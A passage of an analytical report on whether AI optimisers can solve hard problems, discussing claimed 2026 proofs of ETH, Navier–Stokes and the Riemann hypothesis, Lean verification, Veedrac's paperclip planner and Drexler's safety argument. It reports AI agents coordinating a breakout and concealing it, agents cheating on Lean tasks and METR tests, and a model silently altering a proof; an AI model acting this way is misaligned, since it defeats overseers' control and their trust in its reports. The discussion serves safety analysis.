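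Each proof is an algorithm that counts all the satisfying settings of a formula. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as 2^O(n · log log n / √log n). The old bound of 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386 · n), so the new algorithms replace the fixed number 0.386 with the fraction log log n / √log n, multiplied by an unknown constant. This fraction eventually falls below any positive number, which is why ETH would be false, but it falls extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and set the constant to 1, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables and a half for 2^256 variables. It drops below 0.386 only at about 2^558 variables, or 10^168, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

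OpenAI also published a version of its proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version covers a slightly weaker result, with (log log n)² in place of log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The weaker result would still disprove ETH. But under the same generous assumption about the constant, an algorithm with this running time would be faster than the old one only when the number of variables passed 2^1,000,000.

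The real constants are worse. Ruhollah Majdoddin calculated them in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* and explained why they are so large. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a sum over a network in which every node is linked to every other. It rewrites this sum as a combination of easier sums, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each extra level multiplies the exponent in the running time by a constant factor, about 0.7 in one version, but squares the number of nodes that the network must have at the start.

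The method needs too many levels. Translating 3-SAT makes the sum so large that the method beats existing algorithms only if it cuts the exponent to roughly a ten-thousandth of the exponent for trying every possibility. If each level multiplies the exponent by 0.7, this takes about 27 levels. A network that started with two nodes and squared their number 27 times would end up with about 2^134,000,000 nodes.

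For general 3-SAT formulas, Majdoddin estimates that the published algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones at around 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His own improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with 2.6 billion digits. He also proved a limit on all algorithms that merge nodes in a grid pattern, as Anthropic's does, and concluded that none of them can beat the best earlier ones below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting for formulas with fewer than 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables, according to a calculation by Szeider that Majdoddin cites.

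Majdoddin wrote his paper with help from Anthropic's models, and he counts only the largest term in the running time. However, the terms he leaves out could only raise the figures, and his model exactly reproduces a result that Szeider obtained separately for Anthropic's algorithm. Interia gives a much lower threshold of ten million variables, but it doesn't name the analysis behind that figure, which is incompatible with both calculations.

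### The review, and what follows for other problems

Impagliazzo and Paturi, both at the University of California San Diego, are organising an independent examination of the proofs with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis. The three have warned that their participation does not certify the proofs. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they also asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. The examination was still in progress when the university described it on 19 November, and Eurasia Review's coverage of events up to 25 November mentions no verdict. The organisers hope to produce a readable exposition and to hold an online conference before the end of 2026.

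Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, and on 25 November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added another argument against ETH. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as refuted, whereas *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still refers to "reported" algorithms. An outright mistake seems unlikely, because there are two separate proofs and the company behind each says it was checked in Lean. The main remaining risk is that the formal statements differ from the theorem people take them to express, which Lean cannot detect.

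Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems need a long time. Brunner and colleagues show that most of these conclusions survive with small changes if they rest instead on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms don't contradict it because their exponent, n divided by something that grows very slowly, is larger than n^0.99 when n is large. For a travelling salesman whose destinations are points on a flat map, ETH implied that no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than n^0.5, and the older conjecture still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

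A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically speed up every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT, because the translation may add variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples that would benefit, such as *vertex cover*, the problem of placing cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every road has one at an end. Problems whose solution must be connected are less promising. A natural way to write this requirement as clauses takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new running time is no better than exponential in n. A delivery round must also be connected, since it can't include a separate loop that never reaches the depot. So the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances probably has the same problem.

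None of this makes a general optimiser faster in practice. Williams told AFP, in an interview published as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that it was "still a theoretical result", though one that might open the way to much more efficient computing. Impagliazzo saw no threat to computer security from the algorithms themselves, but in the French version of the interview, Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, he added that later work building on them might require stronger encryption.

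In November both companies also claimed to have proved a limit on fast computation. Suppose we give each road on a map its own algebraic symbol, multiply the symbols along each possible round trip, and add up the products. According to the new papers, no method that uses only additions and multiplications can calculate this sum in a polynomial number of steps. This would separate the classes VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which states that no human mathematician had checked the proof. Even if the claim is right, it sets no lower limit on the time needed to plan a delivery round, because the dispatcher needs only one good route and can find it without calculating a sum over all of them.

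### What more computing power and small advantages can buy

Branwen also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and a powerful agent can buy more computers. How much this helps depends on how running time grows with the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the size, as in Naam's chemistry example, a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large. If it grows as 1.307^n, the same machine can handle only 26 more variables, and at 2^n only ten more. Branwen's argument therefore holds only for problems that were already fairly tractable, not for the exponential cases that most concerned Naam.

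Branwen also replies that people can change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can still find its way if someone sticks barcodes to the floor. If the depot's customers agreed to collect their parcels from lockers, the van would have fewer stops and no delivery hours to respect. Changing the problem is often the most effective way around a hard one, but a general optimiser that only solves the problem it is given can't do this. Whoever writes the formulation has to think of the lockers, or at least allow for them.

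Branwen's last argument is that small improvements can bring large rewards. A parcel company with thin profit margins would gain a great deal from removing the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes. Small advantages also add up over many contests. Going by their ratings, the chess program Komodo in 2016 had an expected score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning a five-game match is 99.8%. Naam's premise that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly greater reward therefore fails, at least where people compete.

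However, the advantage still has a limit, and for some problems people know what it is. In 2007, a lower bound showed that the best known tour of the world's cities was within 0.0474% of the optimum, so no AI, however intelligent, could have shortened it by more than that. Naam was right that more intelligence helps little in such cases. A general optimiser would have to make its gains on problems where the best known answer is still far from the best known bound, or where nobody has found a good heuristic yet.

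Naam's argument is also hard to get around when an approximate answer is worthless and the problem has no structure for a solver to use. For example, someone trying to break a well-designed cipher can't tell when a guess has 127 of the key's 128 bits right, so they can't improve their guesses step by step. With a thousand times as many computers, they could search for a key only ten bits longer in the same time.

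## The mathematical proofs AI systems found in 2026, and what they cost

In 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that people had tried to prove for decades, some of them within days. These proofs are some of the best evidence that computers can solve very hard problems in practical time. Searching for a proof is less hopeless than searching for a cipher key, even though a proof with one false step proves nothing, because mathematics has more structure than a cipher. Mathematicians and AI systems can solve an easier version of a problem first, or borrow an idea from a related one.

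### The Navier–Stokes run

Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how air and water move. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Under the official formulation, a proof of any one of four statements solves the problem. A and B are versions of the claim that flows always stay smooth, and C and D of the claim that they can break down.

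OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D, the problem's two statements that smooth solutions can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, becomes longer and thinner, and spins faster and faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

The company started on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked at the same time in groups. Each agent could read a stored copy of the internet, run programs and message others in its group. Some groups were assigned to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down.

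The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) can break down even if no outside force acts on it. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

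According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years. The true figure is lower because the effort began with smaller groups. Like the 85 years of computing behind the Swedish tour, this work can be finished quickly only if it can run in parallel and somebody pays for all the computers at once.

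### What the agents started from

The 88 hours do not include the earlier work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found the approach. They had developed a way to add up infinitely many smooth layers of flow so that the combined flow breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, a version of the equations without viscosity. However, the combined outside force was no longer smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on their work. The agents therefore had to find only the last part of the proof, though the specialists had not managed that part.

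Whether they had further help is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had been using several companies' AI models on the same family of problems. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of this direction from their unpublished work, and whether what they had typed into Codex played a part. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before publication. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule it out. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* points out that outsiders cannot verify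 these assurances.

The dispute also affects how much the run proves about feasibility, because a hint can eliminate most of a search. In Levin's search, a hint that fixes 20 bits of the right program cuts the work by a factor of about a million. If OpenAI's account is correct, its only hint from the pair was a false rumour that they had solved Navier–Stokes, when they had actually solved the Euler problem. Even so, the rumour gave the company a reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem it might otherwise have left alone.

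### One optimisation process or ten thousand researchers

The work in Lean comes close to fitting the definition of an optimisation process. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop in which a model writes a formal proof, guided by a natural-language proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. This is Levin's method with a trained model in place of the list of all programs, so the search spends its time on candidates that resemble successful proofs.

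The 88 hours before that were an optimisation process only in the sense that a university department is one. OpenAI's account mentions no mechanical test that scored the agents' ideas during the work. The agents judged for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing and tried to convince one another in millions of messages. The staff decided which problem should get more agents, supplied the Euler solution, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through.

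This difference matters for the safety claim because a programmer can read a program that only lists and scores candidates and confirm that it does nothing else. Nobody can do this for 10,000 agents that run code and write to each other, and OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation instead. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had previously coordinated a breakout and tried to conceal it. Even an excellent proof checker such as Lean's does not keep agents to the task. In a Google DeepMind experiment that The Next Web also cites, 100 agents worked on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated after being told not to.

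### What the other proofs cost

In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a much cheaper effort from the summer. OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to solve ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least ten years. It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, at the public prices of an earlier model. Willison notes that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

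A trial by the research institute Epoch AI suggests how much this omission could matter. Epoch gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. The model solved two. The trial cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 for each solution. If OpenAI's attempts had succeeded equally rarely, it would have needed about 340 of them to get ten proofs. At $2,000 each, they would have cost $680,000, compared with $20,000 for the ten successful attempts alone. The problems and budgets were different, so there is no particular reason to expect the same success rate, but nobody can calculate the average cost of a proof without knowing how many attempts failed.

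Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) the agents produced for the Millennium problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of these went to Navier–Stokes, which would have cost $6.5 million. This agrees with Bubeck's "several million", although the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The newsletter thezvi quotes his letter at length and mentions a timeline of about six weeks, from a related result by OpenAI on 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, adapting an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis.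 The argument did not carry over directly because it depended on something like calculus, which does not work on whole numbers. A long chain of transformations, whose length Claude suggested, took its place. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power they used. That makes it impossible to tell whether anyone without a large company's computers could have done the same.

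| Effort | Problems tried | Time | Computing cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten proofs | unknown | – | under $2,000 per solved problem | 10 |
| Epoch's Erdős trial | 68 | up to 72 hours each | up to $300 each | 2 |
| OpenAI's Millennium run | all open Millennium problems and some others | 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, plus 17 for Lean | several million dollars for Navier–Stokes | Navier–Stokes and unforced Euler |
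| Alpöge and Claude | Riemann hypothesis | about six weeks | undisclosed | Riemann hypothesis and a more general version |

All of these times are practical for somebody who needs the answer, but the success rate is a weakness. Only Epoch's trial started with a fixed list of problems and counted every failure, and 66 of its 68 problems remained unsolved. Its budgets were tiny compared with that of the Navier–Stokes run, so the result does not show what a few million dollars per problem would achieve. OpenAI's run does not show this either, because the company moved its agents away from the other Millennium problems before trying them as fully as Navier–Stokes.

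The size of the Riemann proof shows how much the trained model contributes. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean files total about 239 million bytes, or 1.9 billion bits. A procedure like Hutter's, which lists all proofs in order of length, might have to go through 2^1,900,000,000 others before reaching this one. Even if people greatly simplify the proof, as Alpöge expects, a blind search would have no chance of finding it.

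### What a checker establishes

A Lean file states a theorem and its proof, and a checker confirms that every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and he published no readable version, but it was confirmed the day after he announced it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains its main mathematics library. The two groups ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the result.

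The two organisations certified the statement as well as the proof. People had to check the statement, because Lean cannot check whether it is the one mathematicians had in mind, and a difference can be hard to see. Suppose the dispatcher wants a rule against overloaded vans and writes in Lean that a van's capacity minus its load must be at least zero. If she has declared both quantities to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 500 minus 600 as 0, since natural numbers cannot be negative. Every overloaded van then satisfies her rule, so Lean could approve a schedule that overloads vans even though it is working correctly. Anyone looking for such mistakes only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, not the 17 million lines.

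An accepted Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying written proof is right. To demonstrate this, Bastounis and his colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a school exercise, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the faulty argument was sound.

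The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step of the paper limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, provided that its input does not vary too sharply either. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, because it assumes more about the input. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the paper and the Lean version have different bounds and different arguments for them. Astra took a little over three minutes to point out each mismatch when asked, but confirming them by hand took much longer.

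Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but the written argument still needs ordinary review. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is a serious problem for a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper and use it elsewhere, because nobody included that purpose in the formulation.

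Bastounis and his colleagues also argue that a fully faithful translation of mathematical texts into Lean is harder than any computational problem, because resolving an ambiguity in the text can require solving problems that no program can solve. This is another worst-case result. It rules out a perfect translator for all texts but does not show how well a translator could do with the papers mathematicians actually write.

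Official recognition will take longer than the checks. According to International Business Times, the Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November.

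In October OpenAI claimed that its model had proved part of a Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof secret while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders had nothing to check. The model may have found the proof quickly, but other people could not use or trust it until somebody had read it.

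### Problems without a checker

In a post that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, expected the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. This is worth taking seriously because a test lets a search reject bad candidates without human help, and it can also provide the feedback from which a model learns to make better guesses. Programs, circuit designs and delivery schedules can all be tested this way.

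Whether a search like this is practical depends largely on how quickly and cheaply each candidate can be tested. Suppose a search has to test a million candidates. If a computer can test one per second, 10,000 computers will finish in less than two minutes. If each test is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, a hundred laboratories will need almost two hundred years. A search for a new drug could run far fewer tests, so it would need much better guesses, or a simulation accurate enough to replace most of the experiments. Davidad's plan, discussed later in this report, relies on such formal models of the physical world.

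In AI research, a computer can measure whether a program runs faster, but whether an experiment answers an interesting question is a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam saw no upward trend in how OpenAI's models performed on the company's real research tasks.

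Two papers are a small sample, and both findings predate the Riemann proof. They do not contradict Yudkowsky, who limited his claim to things that one can definitely test, but they are evidence against assuming that fast progress on theorems means equally fast progress on research as a whole. Understanding AI suggests that AI models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, but considers it just as possible that the Riemann proof foreshadows faster progress in AI.

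Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) approaches the same issue through research on human experts. People become experts by trying things and finding out how well they worked, and without that feedback, long experience teaches them little. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters are among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts are among those that perform badly. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst faces a different situation each time and may never learn who was right.

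Learning from feedback also requires a field to contain regularities. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who considered long-term political forecasting impossible for this reason. Their example is that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Small errors also grow over time, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computation. Similar growth makes large optimisation problems hard, but in forecasting a faster computer cannot make up for missing data.

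Sotala nevertheless thought that AI could go well beyond human ability, because having a limit does not mean that people are close to it. His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events. The most accurate participants did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, and their forecasts 300 days ahead were better than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. They were rarely experts on the countries concerned. So there was room for improvement in a field where experienced professionals had done badly. But the tournament scored forecasts on questions with definite answers, such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile before a certain date, so it shows what people can do when someone has turned a vague subject into testable questions.

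A week before the Riemann proof was announced, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to Yudkowsky. About a month before that, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050". thezvi also shows a forecast in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later concluded that it should have considered why anyone was asking, since the proof might already have existed.

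## A planner with no goals of its own, in Veedrac's thought experiment

A mathematical proof does no harm if nobody acts on it, but people ask for plans in order to carry them out. A general optimiser is appealing partly because it would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to hide anything harmful in its plans. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac (2022) describes such a planner and argues that its answers could still be deadly.

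### The question about paperclips

In the essay, the reader has built a highly intelligent language model, a program that predicts text, but has kept it weak in every way that seemed dangerous. It has no wants or memory, and in one go it can do only about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It has no conception of itself as a particular program on a particular computer, and it cannot build up discoveries of its own. For several days it answers questions well and does nothing suspicious.

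Then the owner needs a lot of paperclips and asks for the best way to get them by tomorrow. The model recommends two online shops. The owner asks for a better way, and the model replies with a program of a few lines. This program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

The owner reads the program, understands it and decides not to run it. The program shows no sign of a hidden motive. Writing it required only the knowledge that language models can produce simple programs and that trying many ideas at once is a good way to reach a target. The model had no information about the computer it was running on, so even the name of the command that would call the model was a guess.

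Veedrac suggests that if the owner had run the program, it might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. In the worst version, one call to the model returns a comment that the calls are badly coordinated, along with a program to coordinate them. Later calls improve that program, and the system spreads to other computers. One branch starts recording its results, becomes better organised than the rest, and shuts them down. The surviving branch pursues paperclips without limit and ends up killing people, although the model at its core is no smarter than before and still has no goals of its own.

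The tiger in the essay's title stands for the search for ever better answers. The teeth stand for agents (systems that act to reach a target), because agents happen to be the most effective tool available for that search.

### The argument in steps

Without the story, the argument is roughly this:

1. A system that developers have optimised to give good answers will sometimes find better ones than they had in mind.
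2. If the target lies in the outside world, some of the best answers set up a process that pursues the target and adapts to obstacles.
3. If such a process is effective enough, it causes harm that the question did not mention.
4. Therefore a planner that wants nothing can return a plan that does harm when somebody carries it out.

The conclusion follows, and none of the premises says anything about what the planner wants.

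The first premise fits a general optimiser better than it fits the model in the story. Veedrac admits that nobody trained the model to give answers so much better than the texts it learned from, and a text predictor might well keep recommending shops. A general optimiser, by definition, looks for the highest score, so the owner would get the self-calling program if it scored highest and the search found it.

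The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Developers now routinely let AI models run code and work alongside many copies of themselves, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents, so the program that the owner refused to run no longer looks unusual. But the worst ending also requires good judgement about plans that a computer can't score, and AI models are still weaker at this. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, asked several models to design new tests for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of these tests useful.

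Veedrac concedes that the owner's refusal to run the program could support the opposite moral, since an intelligent agent that wanted its program to run would have made refusing much harder. This is a real advantage of a planner without goals, but it helps only people who can understand the plan. A few lines of code are easy to read, but the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million. Anyone with a plan of that length would have to rely on a checker, which tests only what somebody has written into the formulation. Not every owner will be careful, either. One commenter on the essay expected somebody to build a tool that runs such code at the press of a button.

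Veedrac then tightens the rules. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If it may only advise a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines, which anyone could turn into a weapon. If it may only improve existing technology, it improves computers, and somebody else uses them to build a dangerous AI. The first case shows that banning one tool leaves similar tools available. The other two would apply equally to a team of brilliant human engineers. Veedrac compares them to human history, in which people studied physics and biology for harmless reasons and ended up close to nuclear and biological weapons. These two cases are about powerful technology in general, and they don't justify the essay's much stronger claim that all models will eventually kill people through agents.

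### Whether planning can be separated from acting

One reader summarised the essay as claiming that agency and optimisation power are independent, and Veedrac accepted the summary. Another commenter called the claim clearly false under any reasonable definition of the two terms. In practice, people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine a planner that works out every step in advance and an agent that merely executes them. The same commenter also complained that the essay reads more like a story than an argument.

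Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its steps one at a time, as needed, but that being good at finding the next step is different from taking it or wanting someone to take it. A nuclear weapon is highly optimised for its purpose but isn't an agent, while dogs are agents that pose little danger.

The distinction seems sound to me in principle, but the objection matters for how people would use a general optimiser. A delivery schedule worked out at six in the morning cannot account for a road that closes at ten. The dispatcher could ask for a new schedule every ten minutes, and then she and the optimiser together would behave much like an agent. Or she could ask for a program that revises the schedule by itself. The more often conditions change, the more such a program would outperform a fixed schedule. So the objection, if it is right, supports the premise that the best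 answers to open-ended questions are often processes that adapt.

### How much room the answers leave

Another commenter argued that most extremely optimised answers are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous equipment, but the answer is just a number on paper. Veedrac agreed that the number is harmless, but attributed this to the narrow domain, which leaves hardly anything to optimise. If someone asks instead for the shortest program that would get the measurement made, the answer could be dangerous. In a wide domain, optimising for even an innocent-sounding target can be fatal. Veedrac's example is a baseball optimised for speed, which would end the world if taken to the extreme.

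A commenter tried to explain this by pointing out that human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, such as the amount of oxygen in the air and the virulence of viruses. Pushing one quantity to an extreme, or holding it at an extremely precise value, tends to disturb others. The commenter concluded that after perfect optimisation of any one quantity, we should expect the world to look like a random draw from all the states the Earth could be in.

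This argument goes too far, for much the same reason that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out a general optimiser. It assumes all states are equally likely, but a real search starts from a particular state, and a plan that changes little usually takes fewer resources than one that changes a lot. However, this favours the smaller plan only if the objective counts the resources used.

Whether a domain is narrow depends on what its answers can do once somebody uses them, not on how many candidates it contains. There are about 10^30 ways to divide a hundred parcels between two vans, and every one of them is only a division of parcels. Fifteen typed characters allow about as many messages, but some of those are commands that delete the files on a computer. A narrow domain leaves little room for harm, but still some. The dispatcher's first schedule was only a list of stops, yet it kept a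 driver at the wheel for fourteen hours. The next section discusses some proposals that narrow the choice further, until only one answer is acceptable.

### Drexler on optimisation as a constraint

Three years before the essay, Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that strong optimisation can make AI safer. Optimising a machine for one task takes away its ability to do others. A racing car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program will not be able to plan a route for a vehicle, because that ability would use computing power without contributing to the translation.

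Developers can use this by heavily penalising the use of computing power while they optimise a system, which will then lose whatever its task doesn't require. The penalty need not match the real cost of computing. What the system loses may include the capacity for what Drexler calls "perverse plans", which work in unexpected ways and have surprising side effects. Developers can also withhold information, since a system cannot use facts that it never received and cannot infer. Drexler concludes that optimised components would have no spare time to think about world domination.

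Drexler and Veedrac contradict each other less than they seem to. Drexler's racing car illustrates what happens when developers optimise a system for a task, while Veedrac worries about the answers that the finished system gives. The racing-car argument applies only weakly to a general optimiser, which has to accept problems from any field and so must keep many of the abilities that a translation program would lose. Drexler also allows that some combinations of safe components could behave in harmful and unexpected ways. He expects developers to learn which combinations to avoid, but one such combination is a program that calls a harmless model over and over, and in the story the model itself proposed that program.

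The rest of Drexler's argument is more useful here because it concerns the objective. He expects stronger optimisation to reduce risk if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and unintended effects on people. If only today's deliveries in one town count, the optimiser gains nothing from influencing next year's. If side effects lower the score, a better search will be better at avoiding them. Drexler says the usual fears assume open-ended objectives and weak limits on resources. The question about paperclips comes close to having such an objective. "By tomorrow" sets a deadline, but "lots" has no upper limit, and there is no penalty for using resources or causing side effects.

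### One objective, two harmful plans

Suppose that an office wants 10,000 paperclips by tomorrow. Each paperclip up to that number scores one point, and any more score nothing. The optimiser is considering three plans:

| Plan | Paperclips | Computer-hours | Score if computing is free | Score at 10 points per computer-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the usual shop | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 8,990 |
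| Run a program that copies itself onto other computers and keeps ordering | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Order from a workshop that tips its waste acid into a river | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 9,990 |

With no penalty for computing, the self-copying program beats the shop by 1,000 points. With a penalty of ten points per computer-hour, it falls far behind, and any penalty above about two points would have been enough to make it lose. Nobody had to foresee this program or write a rule against it, because the penalty counts against any plan that needs a lot of computing, including dangerous plans that nobody has imagined. This is a strong argument for Drexler's approach.

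The limit on how many paperclips count is just as important as the deduction for computer time. Without the limit, if the program could get a million paperclips, it would score 995,000 points and win easily. The office would have to deduct about 2,000 points per computer-hour to prevent this.

However, penalising computing time cannot make the optimiser prefer the shop to the workshop, because both plans use one computer-hour. Penalising spending would probably make matters worse, since tipping acid into a river is cheaper than treating it. The office doesn't pay for the damage, so penalising the office's use of resources cannot account for it. A stronger search would only make the optimiser more likely to find the supplier that saves money in this way. To rule out the workshop, somebody has to think of pollution and include it in the objective.

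Drexler's remedy is the penalty for unintended effects. Nobody could list all of these effects, so he suggests training a separate model on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would disapprove of. This model would probably predict disapproval of the acid if the plan mentioned it, but it could not do so if the plan gave only the workshop's name and price list. If the optimiser uses the predicted approval as part of its objective, a strong search might also find plans for which the model wrongly predicts approval.

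### A measured case of optimisation against the scorer

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how poorly a score can reflect what the testers meant to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consisted of over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, or how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

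Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several informative long tasks.

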